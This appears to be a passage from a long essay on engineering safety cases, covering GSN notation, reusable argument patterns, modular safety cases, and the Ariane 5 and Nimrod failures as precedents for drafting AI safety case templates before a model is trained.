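# Safety elements out of context and reusable safety case patterns as precedents for AI safety case templates

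## Safety cases and the problem of writing one early

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain especially, new nuclear, railway and defence systems need one before the authorities will approve them. Engineers finish the argument after the system has been built and tested, but they often write large parts of it much earlier. Since 2011, car suppliers have had a formal procedure for developing a "safety element out of context", a component whose eventual vehicle is still unknown. Since 2024, researchers have also drafted outline safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, before anyone knows what a particular model will be able to do.

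*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and most of its theory to the 1990s. Regulators used to write detailed construction codes and accept an operator's claim of safety if the operator met the code. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) describes how this changed after accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Both industries had safety standards and had paid some attention to safety, but on Kelly's account nobody had thoroughly demonstrated that designers and operators had considered the dangers systematically. Regulators then required operators to make the argument for safety themselves.

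The definition requires only "acceptable" safety because absolute safety is unattainable. It includes use and environment because almost anything is dangerous if misused. Kelly gives the example of a house-brick, which nobody could show to be safe without first saying what it is for.

### Who writes it, who reviews it and what it decides

In British defence projects, under the Ministry of Defence guidance in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the contractor often writes the safety case and keeps it up to date. The case still belongs to a member of the ministry's project team who holds formally delegated responsibility for safety. The full case is a body of evidence too large and scattered for anyone to sign, so reviewers work from a report that summarises it. A project safety committee and, if the project has one, an independent safety auditor examine the report before the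 responsible team member authorises it. Some systems also need a regulator's approval.

Under the ASEMS guidance, "not safe enough" is a valid conclusion for a safety case. The "duty holder", usually someone in the military command that will operate the equipment, then decides whether to use it anyway. Other industries give the regulator a veto. The operator of an oil production platform in British waters must normally send its safety case to the regulator six months before starting up, and may not start until the regulator has accepted it.

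Carmakers largely judge their own systems. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the guideline volume of the international standard ISO 26262, the manufacturer appoints assessors to recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection of its more safety-critical systems. Assessors may also visit suppliers, but their conclusions there are limited in scope and feed into the manufacturer's own assessment. ISO's reason is that only the complete system can be judged to have achieved safety or not, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to argue that a part is safe on its own.

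### One small argument: the airbag

An airbag that deploys when there is no crash can cause one. ISO uses this hazard as an example and derives from it the safety goal that the airbag does not deploy unless a crash requires it. A possible design has two independent accelerometers, which sense sudden changes of speed along different axes, and two independent firing circuits. The squib, the small charge that sets off the airbag, fires only if both circuits close.

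If each accelerometer controls one circuit, an engineer could make the following case. The claim is the safety goal. The argument is that a false firing needs both circuits to close at once, which no single broken part can cause, and that ordinary driving never jolts the car hard enough to make both sensors register a crash. The evidence is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a given event, and the results of driving the car over potholes and kerbs. The context is this particular car and a definition of which crashes require an airbag. The car matters because a jolt that indicates a collision in a small hatchback may indicate only a rough track in an off-road vehicle.

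Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, because prose hides their structure. Kelly reprints a paragraph from a real industrial safety case so tangled in cross-references that its meaning is hard to recover. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, gives each part of an argument its own shape. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In its terms the airbag argument looks like this:

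| GSN element | Shape | Airbag example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | G1: The airbag does not deploy unless a crash occurs that requires it |
| Context | Rounded box | C1: Definition of a crash that requires deployment in this car |
| Strategy (how the lower goals support the upper one) | Parallelogram | S1: Argument over broken parts and over false alarms from working parts |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A1: The two channels share no part whose failure could affect both |
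| Goal | Rectangle | G2: No single fault closes both firing circuits |
| Goal | Rectangle | G3: No jolt in ordinary driving makes both accelerometers report a crash |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Sn1, under G2: Fault tree for unintended deployment |
| Solution | Circle | Sn2, under G3: Rough-road test results |

Arrows with solid heads run from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its solution. These arrows represent support. The author asserts that if G2 and G3 are true, that is enough to establish G1. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context and the assumption. In GSN, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and everything below the point where it is attached depends on it.

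That makes A1 the obvious assumption for a reviewer to challenge. If both channels draw on one power supply, a single electrical fault might close both circuits, and the fault tree under G2 would give much weaker support. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says reviewers should look for this kind of hidden dependence, and warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A good reviewer would also notice that the diagram doesn't address whether the bag will inflate in a real crash. Requiring two circuits makes that harder, since one dead circuit is now enough to stop it. A full safety case needs a separate argument that the bag will inflate when it should.

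The London consultancy Adelard developed the other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which is based on Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). A claim concerns some property of the system, evidence is the starting point for the reasoning, and an argument links the two by a stated rule of inference. The airbag example can be written in CAE almost unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield also sort arguments by type. An engineer might show from the wiring that one closed circuit cannot fire the squib (deterministic), estimate how often both sensors will fail together (probabilistic), or point to the skill of the staff and the quality of the development process (qualitative). They note that two independent arguments for a claim are better than one because if either is flawed, the other can still support the claim.

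### Parts that can be prepared in advance

Most of the airbag argument is not specific to airbags. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid observed that engineers repeatedly used the same approaches across safety cases, especially within a single field. An argument pattern is a reusable piece of safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Here it might begin with "{Device} does not {act} unless {condition} occurs", followed by the claim that two independent channels must agree. Engineers instantiate the pattern by filling in the blanks with the facts and evidence of one system. For this car, they would fill in "airbag", "deploy" and "a crash that requires it", then add the fault tree and test results.

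A template is a prepared outline of a whole safety case, or a large part of one, for a class of systems. One for front airbags would include the pattern just described along with arguments about a bag that fails to inflate, or one that inflates against a child seat. (GSN users also speak of a "template argument" in a narrower sense, a fully worked-out pattern that comes with a table of data for its blanks.)

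A safety case module is a self-contained part of a safety case that states its claims and what it needs from other parts. The firm that makes the accelerometers could write one claiming that the sensor measures deceleration accurately, provided it has a steady power supply and a rigid mounting. A contract expresses these as assumptions and guarantees. The supplier guarantees that the sensor's error will stay below a stated figure, assuming the carmaker keeps the voltage within stated limits and bolts the sensor to a rigid part of the body. The guarantee does not apply if the carmaker bolts the sensor to a flexible panel.

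### Why engineers begin before the design is finished

Many projects used to leave the safety case until the design and the safety analysis were complete. Bishop and Bloomfield call the result a "bolt-on" accessory and report that fitting one to a finished system is slow and expensive. A safety case begun after the design is finished also cannot shape the design. If the airbag reviewer spots the shared power supply on a sketch, an engineer can fix it by redrawing a line. Once the factory is ready to start production, the company must either redesign the unit and delay the car or look for a way to argue around the flaw.

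Kelly describes some teams that wrote the safety case late and had to discard finished products because no satisfactory safety argument for them was possible. Other teams had to defend whatever design they received, and relied on probability estimates where a built-in safeguard would have been more convincing. Writing the case late also loses information, because the reasons for a design choice are easiest to record at the time.

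The best-documented example in Kelly's paper is the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, the British nuclear site. Its designers worked largely without the safety staff until they had a firm proposal. The safety department then found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing safety case. An expensive redesign, again completed before work on the safety case, also had significant problems. Only the third redesign, which took the safety case into account from the start, produced a plant that anyone could argue was safe.

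A delay in finishing a safety assessment can by itself cost a lot of money. The software that shuts down the Darlington nuclear reactors in Canada took about 50 person-years to assess, probably more effort than it took to write. Bishop and Bloomfield report that the assessment delayed the start of the reactor and cost many millions of dollars in lost income. They do not say that starting the assessment earlier would have avoided this.

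None of this is a controlled comparison. Kelly remarks that few practitioners are willing to publicise such failures. Habli and colleagues judge the evidence for the value of safety cases in general to be poor, and the published accounts of successful large projects to be detailed anecdotes. The case for starting early rests mostly on the point about design, which needs little empirical support, and on a few accounts consistent with it.

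British defence standards came to require engineers to start the safety case early. The software standard provided for three versions: a preliminary one after the review of the system requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before the system enters service. Engineers usually have no detailed design to analyse or test when they write the preliminary version, but they can still define the scope of the final case, list the main hazards, and set out how they intend to argue for safety and with what kinds of evidence. The customer or regulator can then object to the approach while it is still easy to change. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the basic structure of the argument to stay much the same from then on, while the evidence changes from planned to actual, for example from a target level of test coverage to the level the testers achieved.

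Until that happens, assumptions take the place of evidence. The ASEMS guidance treats this as normal early in a project, but says the strength of the claim then depends on how realistic the assumptions are. It recommends listing them in a separate document so that subject experts can review them well before the safety report is due. Writing an argument early also gives a team something to defend. Habli and colleagues count confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary signs, among the credible objections to safety cases. Starting late does not solve this problem, since a team with a finished product and a launch date has even more reason to want a favourable answer.

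### Unknown surroundings and unknown properties

An author who writes a safety case early is missing facts, and it matters a great deal what those facts are about. The accelerometer supplier has finished the sensor and measured its error and failure rate on the bench, but doesn't know the context of use, including how stiff the mounting, how steady the voltage and how rough the roads will be. The supplier can write down the argument's assumptions about the car, and the carmaker can later check each one against the real car.

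In the reverse case, the carmaker has settled every detail of the vehicle but the sensor is still only planned, so the unknowns are properties of the sensor itself. Nobody can measure how often it fails, and there may be ways it could fail that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers face this situation in every preliminary safety case, and they handle it well. They fill the gap in the argument with a target, such as a maximum failure rate, which the part's designers then work to meet.

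Guesses about a product can become design requirements only as far as its designers can choose the properties they need. The developers of a frontier AI model choose its training data and methods, then learn much of what the trained model can do by testing it. Someone who drafts a safety argument before training therefore has to guess about both the model and its surroundings, and can turn only some of those guesses into design requirements. Contracts and declared assumptions were made for suppliers who know their own product but are unsure where it will be used. Can the same methods work for an author who does not yet know the product?

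## Ariane 5, argument patterns and the Nimrod review, 1996 to 2009

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The fault lay in guidance equipment that its makers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well. The equipment failed even though its makers, like the accelerometer supplier, were in the easier of the two situations, putting a familiar component into new surroundings.

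### How flight 501 failed

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. They measured its attitude and movement and sent the figures to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One system was active while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

Part of the software was useful only on the ground, where it aligned the unit by finding the vertical and true north. On Ariane 4, this alignment function kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the project kept it for commonality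 with Ariane 4, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

The board reconstructed what happened next from flight data, the recovered units and the code:

1. Ariane 5 accelerates harder than Ariane 4 and follows a different early path. Its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.
2. The alignment function, still running, calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on that velocity. The result was much higher than the designers had expected.
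3. The software tried to convert the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The conversion had no protection against an oversized value, so it caused an error.
4. Under the specification, any such error had to shut the processor down. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason.
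5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The backup was useless because the Ariane 5 engineers had designed it for random hardware faults, which rarely hit two units at once. Both units ran the same program, so a design error in it was present in both. The airbag argument had the same weak spot in its assumption A1, that the two channels share no part whose failure could affect both.

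The programmers had known that this kind of error was possible. They found seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below the 80% target, and because they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, which cannot gain enough horizontal velocity in its first 40 seconds to cause the error. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision. But the source code gave no reason for it, and the board thought the volume of project documents had in effect hidden it from outside reviewers.

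An assumption of use is a condition that the user of a component must meet for its safety claims to hold. In this case, it would have been that horizontal bias stays within the range of a 16-bit integer for as long as the alignment function runs. Nobody wrote this into the unit's specification as a restriction for the new rocket's engineers to check. The supplier couldn't check it either, because the partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The board thought declaring such restrictions should be compulsory for every mission-critical device.

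The supplier tested the unit against environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would impose, but never against the rocket's countdown and trajectory. The Lions board concluded that a ground test with a turntable and simulated accelerometer signals would have revealed the failure. Engineers also simulated complete flights many times, using a software stand-in for the two units. They had planned to include the real electronics but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but saw a definite risk in treating separate tests, or previous use on Ariane 4, as proof that the units would work in the new rocket. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events.

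The facts needed to prevent the loss were all available before the launch. Some engineers knew the limit of the number format and others knew the trajectory, but nobody put the two together. To connect such facts, the board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it will receive, checking these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment, including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and giving justification documents the same attention as code. This remedy requires somebody to know the component's limits, and nobody knows the limits of an AI model that hasn't been trained yet.

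### What an argument pattern contains

Safety arguments are reused across projects much as software is, and can fail for the same reason. In 1995, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid at York proposed in *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse* to extend a program's safety case from one application to another by analysing what had changed between the two applications.

Safety arguments had no such procedure. In *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid (1997) observed that engineers copied passages from old safety cases into new ones. The context might differ slightly, so that a critical assumption no longer held. Nobody could trace where an argument had been reused, so a faulty one could spread. Only the people who wrote the original argument knew why it had worked. Kelly and McDermid offered argument patterns as a more disciplined way to reuse the same material.

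The idea came from architecture. Christopher Alexander had tried to record why some buildings and streets please people, down to details such as why a courtyard needs a second exit, which gives people a reason to walk through it. Software designers borrowed the approach and added a standard set of headings to keep a record of the reasoning behind each design. Kelly and McDermid adopted these headings. They held that a pattern needs more than a diagram, because an engineer also needs to know where not to use it.

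Their fully documented example, which Kelly wrote in February 1997, covers the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. Under this principle, whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

| Heading | What the pattern's author records there | In the ALARP pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the argument should establish | The developers have sufficiently addressed the identified risks under ALARP |
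| Structure | A GSN diagram with blanks | Separate branches for intolerable, tolerable and negligible risks |
| Applicability | Where the pattern fits and what information it requires | Projects that accept ALARP and have a graded list of hazards, with definitions of the three risk classes and of "disproportionate" |
| Consequences | Claims that still need support once the blanks are full | For example, that further reduction of the risk from {Hazard X} requires disproportionate expense |
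| Pitfalls | Known ways of misusing the pattern | Risk classes with gaps between them; no agreed point at which to stop reducing risk |

The missing sentence about horizontal bias would belong under the "applicability" heading. But the heading is useful only if the author knows what to put there, and an author who has used an argument only once or twice will struggle to see its limits. Kelly's ALARP pattern lists one known use, a safety argument for an industrial press, and has "TBD" under examples.

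The diagrams needed some symbols that ordinary GSN did not have. A smaller pattern from the same paper shows most of them. Its top goal is "{System X} is safe", and its strategy is to argue that each safety-related function of the system is safe. In the current GSN standard the symbols look like this:

| Symbol | Instruction to the user | In this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Curly brackets, with a small triangle under the box | Fill in the blank | {System X} |
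| Hollow diamond under the box | Support this claim | "All system functions are independent" |
| Diamond with a line across it | Fill in the blank, then support the claim | "{Function Y} is safe" |
| Solid dot on an arrow, with a number n | Repeat what follows n times | One goal for each of n functions |
| Solid diamond where an arrow divides | Choose between the branches | Either the functions do not interact, or their interactions are harmless |

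A hollow dot, which this pattern doesn't need, marks a part that the user may include once or leave out. The choice in the last row shows why a pattern can be useful. An engineer who argues function by function can easily forget that two functions that are safe on their own may be dangerous together, but anyone who follows the diagram has to address that possibility.

Kelly and McDermid wanted pieces and structuring ideas that engineers would adapt to each system, and said they did not want to define whole reusable safety cases. A template for an entire class of systems is more ambitious, and its author has to foresee much more.

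### Three hazards, and a fourth

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as its running example. The pump's hazard log, the project's official list of dangers, has three entries: hypoglycaemia (blood sugar falls too low), hyperglycaemia (it rises too high) and infection. Hawkins builds the argument from scratch, but an engineer could also apply Kelly's ALARP pattern to these hazards. The risk grades and safety measures below are invented for illustration.

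The engineer starts with the context: the hazard log and the definitions of the three risk classes and of disproportionate expense. If these definitions make hypoglycaemia an intolerable risk in the first design and the other two risks tolerable, the numbers on the repeated arrows are one for intolerable hazards, two for tolerable hazards and zero for negligible hazards.

The pattern lets the engineer claim either to have eliminated the intolerable hazard, hypoglycaemia, or to have reduced its risk to a tolerable or negligible level. Any pump that delivers insulin could deliver too much, so the engineer can't claim elimination. The engineer instead adds a device that limits the dose and claims that the risk is now tolerable. Hypoglycaemia then needs three further claims, as does each of the other hazards whose risk is tolerable.

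| Hazard | Initial grade | The hazard is unavoidable if patients are to benefit | Measures have reduced the risk | Further reduction would cost disproportionately more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoglycaemia | Intolerable, then tolerable | To be supported | Dose limiter | To be supported |
| Hyperglycaemia | Tolerable | To be supported | Alarm for a blocked line | To be supported |
| Infection | Tolerable | To be supported | Sterile single-use needle | To be supported |

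Including the separate claim that the limiter made hypoglycaemia tolerable, the engineer now has ten claims to support. The work so far might take an afternoon, and it has produced a useful list of jobs but no evidence. Somebody still has to test the limiter, measure how quickly the alarm sounds, and decide how much money is too much to spend on preventing an infection.

The list of hazards also has to come from outside the pattern. In Hawkins's example, experience with earlier infusion pumps reveals a fourth hazard, allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which is missing from the hazard log. If its risk is tolerable, the argument should have had thirteen claims. The ten-claim version would not reveal the omission, because every blank is filled and every hazard in the log has its branch. Engineers could find evidence for all ten claims even if patients were having allergic reactions.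 The engineer has still followed the pattern correctly, because its intent covers only "identified risks".

### What correct instantiation guarantees

York's later patterns concentrated on software. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, present a set of patterns that engineers can combine, covering the claims a reader should expect in any software safety case. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, tried the patterns in two real-world case studies. Their criteria included flexibility, how well the patterns revealed gaps in assurance, and how well they kept attention on the ways software contributes to hazards. These are sensible criteria for a writing aid, but they do not measure whether the systems became safer.

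Engineers still filled in patterns by hand, copying the diagram and replacing the blanks one at a time. In 2013, Denney and Pai's *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* defined mathematically what it means to fill in a pattern correctly and gave an algorithm for doing so automatically.

They treat a pattern P as a graph. Each node has a type, such as goal, strategy or evidence, and some text, which may contain a blank. A blank accepts only values of a stated type, so an engineer cannot put a test method where a requirement should go. Each repeated arrow has a lower and an upper limit on the number of copies, and each choice has limits on how many branches to keep. Four operations turn the pattern into a finished argument:

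- replace a blank with a value of the right type
- select branches at a choice
- make a permitted number of copies at a repetition
- unroll a loop, where part of the pattern refers back to itself

The meaning of the pattern, written ⟦P⟧, is the set of all finished arguments that these operations can produce. An instantiation is correct if it belongs to that set.

The algorithm takes its values from a table, τ. The columns correspond to the blanks, and each row label gives the place where a new piece of argument joins the existing one. Denney and Pai state without proof that if τ complies with the pattern P, then instantiate(P, τ) ∈ ⟦P⟧. To comply, the table must respect the limits on repetition and fill the blanks from the top of the argument down. In the pattern itself, the data must determine how often a part repeats, so that the algorithm doesn't duplicate fixed text unnecessarily, and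 every loop must have an exit.

For the infusion pump, a table with three hazards produces an argument with three hazard branches, and adding allergic reactions to the table produces an argument with four. Both arguments belong to ⟦P⟧ and are correct. Denney and Pai's property connects the argument to the table, but somebody has to check by other means that the table matches the pump.

That check could be harder because the algorithm omits a node from the finished argument when the table has no value for its blank. Denney and Pai mention the alternative of keeping the node and marking it as unfilled. This seems better for safety work, since the mark would let a reviewer ask about a gap they might otherwise never notice.

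The method saves labour. Denney and Pai developed their example from work on an unmanned aircraft, where an argument has to link a large table of requirements to the methods for verifying each one. Reviewers can look for fallacies once, in the small abstract pattern, which is an advantage if they spend the rest of their time assessing the quality of the evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's design was dangerous, and it is at least as likely as not that no part had failed.

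The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review that appears in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, goes through what the authors got wrong:

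| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system reduced the danger in the affected zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition elsewhere |
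| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The critical fire hazard, H73, was in both groups. According to the Review's executive summary, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished, and QinetiQ's representatives signed the work off without having read any of the reports. The project team later graded H73 "tolerable". Under the ALARP pattern, that grade would have required a claim that measures had reduced the risk. The safety case writers could have cited a fire suppression system as one such measure, but that system did not exist.

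Haddon-Cave traced these errors to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The Ariane engineers had also relied on a good record, but it came from a different rocket, while the Nimrod's came from the same aircraft and contained the warnings. Besides the leaking couplings, crews had seen fuel escape from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again. The people who wrote the safety case assumed from the 30 years of flying that the aircraft was safe, and did not go through the records. They also didn't get enough help from the air and ground crews, who could have told them when the duct was hot.

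The Review also criticises safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave found that many followed the same mechanical format and gave the answer the customer wanted. They were written to show that a system was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe, which made them self-fulfilling prophecies. The Review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". Eight years later, *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) still criticised a culture of "paper safety" and listed "prior assumptions of safety" among its faults.

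The Review's executive summary gives little evidence against argument patterns, since it attributes the failure to rushed work, poor supervision and missing checks and does not mention a borrowed argument structure. The chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* adds years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry as a significant cause. Haddon-Cave also believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, which is a strong endorsement of the method.

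The complaint about presuming safety does apply to patterns, however. A typical pattern starts with the claim "{System X} is safe" and has the user work down from it to find support. Some pattern authors even present persuasion as the aim. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) public catalogue, the stated intent of both "Safety Margin" and "Diverse Argument" is to create arguments that "instil a high degree of confidence" and are "resilient to change and criticism". Extra margin and independent lines of evidence are good engineering, but an author who aims to make an argument resist criticism is unlikely to look for its weaknesses.

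### The reply from pattern authors

Kelly had made many of the same criticisms in an article in January 2008, more than a year and a half before the Review appeared, and Haddon-Cave suggested that it should be compulsory reading for many of the people who sell safety cases. According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary, Kelly warned that reuse and familiarity can turn a safety case into a routine product. If every case in a field starts to look the same, reviewers should ask whether the writers are forcing the problem into a structure that was accepted last time. He also warned against claiming that all identified hazards are under control and citing only the hazard log as support. His own ALARP pattern permits a similar shortcut. If nobody has identified an intolerable risk, citing the log is enough to support the claim that the system has none. Outside aviation, Britain's nuclear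 regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod shortcomings and traps as an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

Hawkins, who worked with Kelly on the software patterns, gives a more practical answer, arguing that the existing notations are adequate and that engineers need to change how they work. They should treat the top claim as a question to investigate. After adding each layer of the argument, they should look for serious challenges before adding the next. A challenge may contradict a conclusion directly, as a report of an unlisted hazard does, or undermine the reasoning meant to support it.

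In the pump example, this produces five challenges. The design document may not match the pump that leaves the factory, so the engineers must justify their confidence in the document. Somebody may modify the pump, but tests before release show that it is tamper-proof, so the engineers reject that challenge and record it. Hospital staff may ignore the instructions, so the part of the safety case about operation must deal with that. The hazard log may be incomplete, so the engineers defend the process that produced it and set up a way for users to report new hazards. The allergic reactions are evidence that the log is incomplete, so the engineers add them to it immediately.

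This answers the objection about presuming safety better than a new name would, because the search for flaws becomes part of writing the argument. Hawkins wants the challenges left in the finished document so readers can see which ones the writers considered. But the only evidence for the method is a simplified example, with no comparison of teams that did and did not use it. The writers are also the first to look for flaws in their own argument, although an independent review comes later.

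The allergy became known because people had already used infusion pumps and reported what went wrong. Engineers working on the first device of its kind could record the general challenge that their hazard log may be incomplete, but they would have no such reports to help them identify what was missing.

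## Modular safety cases and the contracts between them, from 2001

Argument patterns help engineers write a new safety case, but they help little when a system's owners keep rearranging it. Around 2000, aircraft designers were moving towards such systems. In a traditional aircraft, navigation, engine control and flight control run on physically separate hardware, so engineers can analyse each one more or less independently. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several of these functions share one fault-tolerant computing system. Engineers can add a function, move one to a different processor or buy the hardware from another vendor, and the system may be able to rearrange itself in flight.

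A traditional safety case covers one fixed arrangement of functions on processors. If ten functions can each run on any of five processors, there are nearly ten million arrangements. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) ruled out justifying every arrangement as far too expensive for all but the smallest systems. A safety case for one chosen arrangement is affordable, but every change requires a new safety case, which removes the flexibility that made integrated modular avionics (IMA) attractive.

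Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules that correspond, as far as possible, to the parts of the system. Engineers who replace one part could then replace its module without changing the others. This works only if each module includes a written record of what it provides to other modules and what it requires from them.

### What the author of a module declares

Some modules support a claim in a higher-level argument, as when a software safety case supports the safety case for a whole aircraft system. Others justify an assumption made in a neighbouring module. For instance, an argument that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard relies on a separate argument that they have identified all the hazards.

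Kelly's module interface has seven items. The example in the right-hand column is a top-level module for a system with three safety-related functions, A, B and C.

| Item | What the author lists | In the top-level module |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals addressed | Claims that other modules may use | System X is acceptably safe |
| 2. Evidence presented | Tests and analyses cited in the module | None |
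| 3. Context defined | Definitions, limits and assumptions | The list of safety-related functions |
| 4. Goals requiring support | Claims left open for a module not yet known | Function C is safe |
| 5. Goals supported elsewhere | Claims that a named module supports | Functions A and B are safe; all functions are independent |
| 6. Evidence held elsewhere | Evidence in a named module | None |
| 7. Context defined elsewhere | Context in a named module | None |

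Item 4 lets the author of the top-level module start early. Some module must eventually show that function C is safe, but the author doesn't need to know who will write that module or how its argument will go.

For item 5, Kelly added a new symbol to GSN, the "away goal". It is an ordinary goal box with the name of another module along the bottom, and that module contains the supporting argument. An away goal can support a claim directly or provide context for it. In the example, the engineer argues separately that each function is safe, which is reasonable only if the functions are independent. An away goal attached to that strategy states the claim of independence and names the module that argues for it. The airbag diagram could also use an away goal for its assumption A1, that the two channels share no part whose failure could affect both, which had no support. The away goal would point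 to a module about the wiring and the power supply.

Authors may leave a claim out of item 1 if it is an internal detail, but they must declare all context and evidence, however deep in the argument it appears. Kelly requires this because reusing a component can be dangerous when its assumptions are undeclared, and gives Ariane 5 as an example. This kind of interface would have listed the programmers' reason for leaving the horizontal bias conversion unprotected under item 3, perhaps as "horizontal velocity stays within the Ariane 4 range while the alignment function runs". Somebody would also have had to declare the new rocket's trajectory in another module, but the Ariane partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's requirements.

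### Joining two modules

An engineer who wants to combine two modules compares their interfaces in three steps:

1. Match goals. Look for a claim that the first module leaves open (item 4) and the second supports (item 1), then look for matches in the other direction.
2. Check consistency. If any goals match, compare the context and evidence of the two modules (items 2 and 3) and look for contradictions.
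3. Resolve cross-references. Wherever one module refers to a claim, a piece of evidence or some context in the other (items 5 to 7), confirm that it exists there.

An open claim may need support from several modules, so a match can be partial. To combine three modules, the engineer joins any two and then joins the result to the third. Two modules may support each other without circular reasoning if the references lead to separate branches of the argument. For example, an application might rely on the operating system to run it on time, while the operating system relies on the application to stay within its allotted memory.

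Kelly compares this to Cliff Jones's 1983 method for specifying programs that run in parallel, which also pairs assumptions with guarantees. In a safety case module, items 4 to 7 are the assumptions, and item 1 is the guarantee. The evidence and context in items 2 and 3 must stay consistent when modules are joined.

The engineer records a successful match in a contract, for which Kelly proposed a table with four parts. It looks like this when filled in with an example that engineers from BAE Systems and other companies later used, in which applications share a computer but must not interfere with each other:

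| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Participating modules | Applications, Architecture |
| Matched goals | Applications requires the claim that the architecture prevents undesired communication between applications; Architecture supports a claim about partitioning, which keeps them apart |
| Context and evidence held to be consistent | Includes a restriction: the partitioning claim covers only partitions p and q |
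| Resolved cross-references | Any away goals, evidence or context that one module cites from the other |

The restriction in the third row matters once somebody puts an application in a third partition, because the claim about partitioning may be true and still not cover that application.

### Temperature ranges and other boundaries

Kelly's own example of an inconsistency is simpler. The argument in one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C, while the argument in another assumes 20–30°C. Both arguments may be sound and their goals may match perfectly. The problem appears only in the second step, when the engineer compares the ranges:

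[10, 20] ∩ [20, 30] = {20}

The combined argument applies at exactly 20°C and nowhere else, which is no use to anyone flying an aircraft.

The engineer can't solve this by editing the ranges, because presumably each one reflects what somebody tested or analysed. If the equipment bay will stay between 15 and 25°C, the first part needs new evidence up to 25°C and the second needs new evidence down to 15°C. The engineer could instead change the bay, for example by cooling it to suit one part and heating the space around the other. A supplier could also offer different guarantees for different temperature ranges. Later researchers developed this idea as "weak" contracts, in contrast to "strong" ones that apply everywhere.

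It would be better to prevent the clash, and Kelly gives three rules for authors who leave a boundary open for a module that someone else will write later.

The first is to avoid narrowing the context unnecessarily. For example, a mains adaptor qualified for 110–250 volts works in countries with either of the two common supply voltages. Kelly accepts that some arguments need a narrow context. A wide range also requires the supplier to pay for tests in conditions that no customer may ever need.

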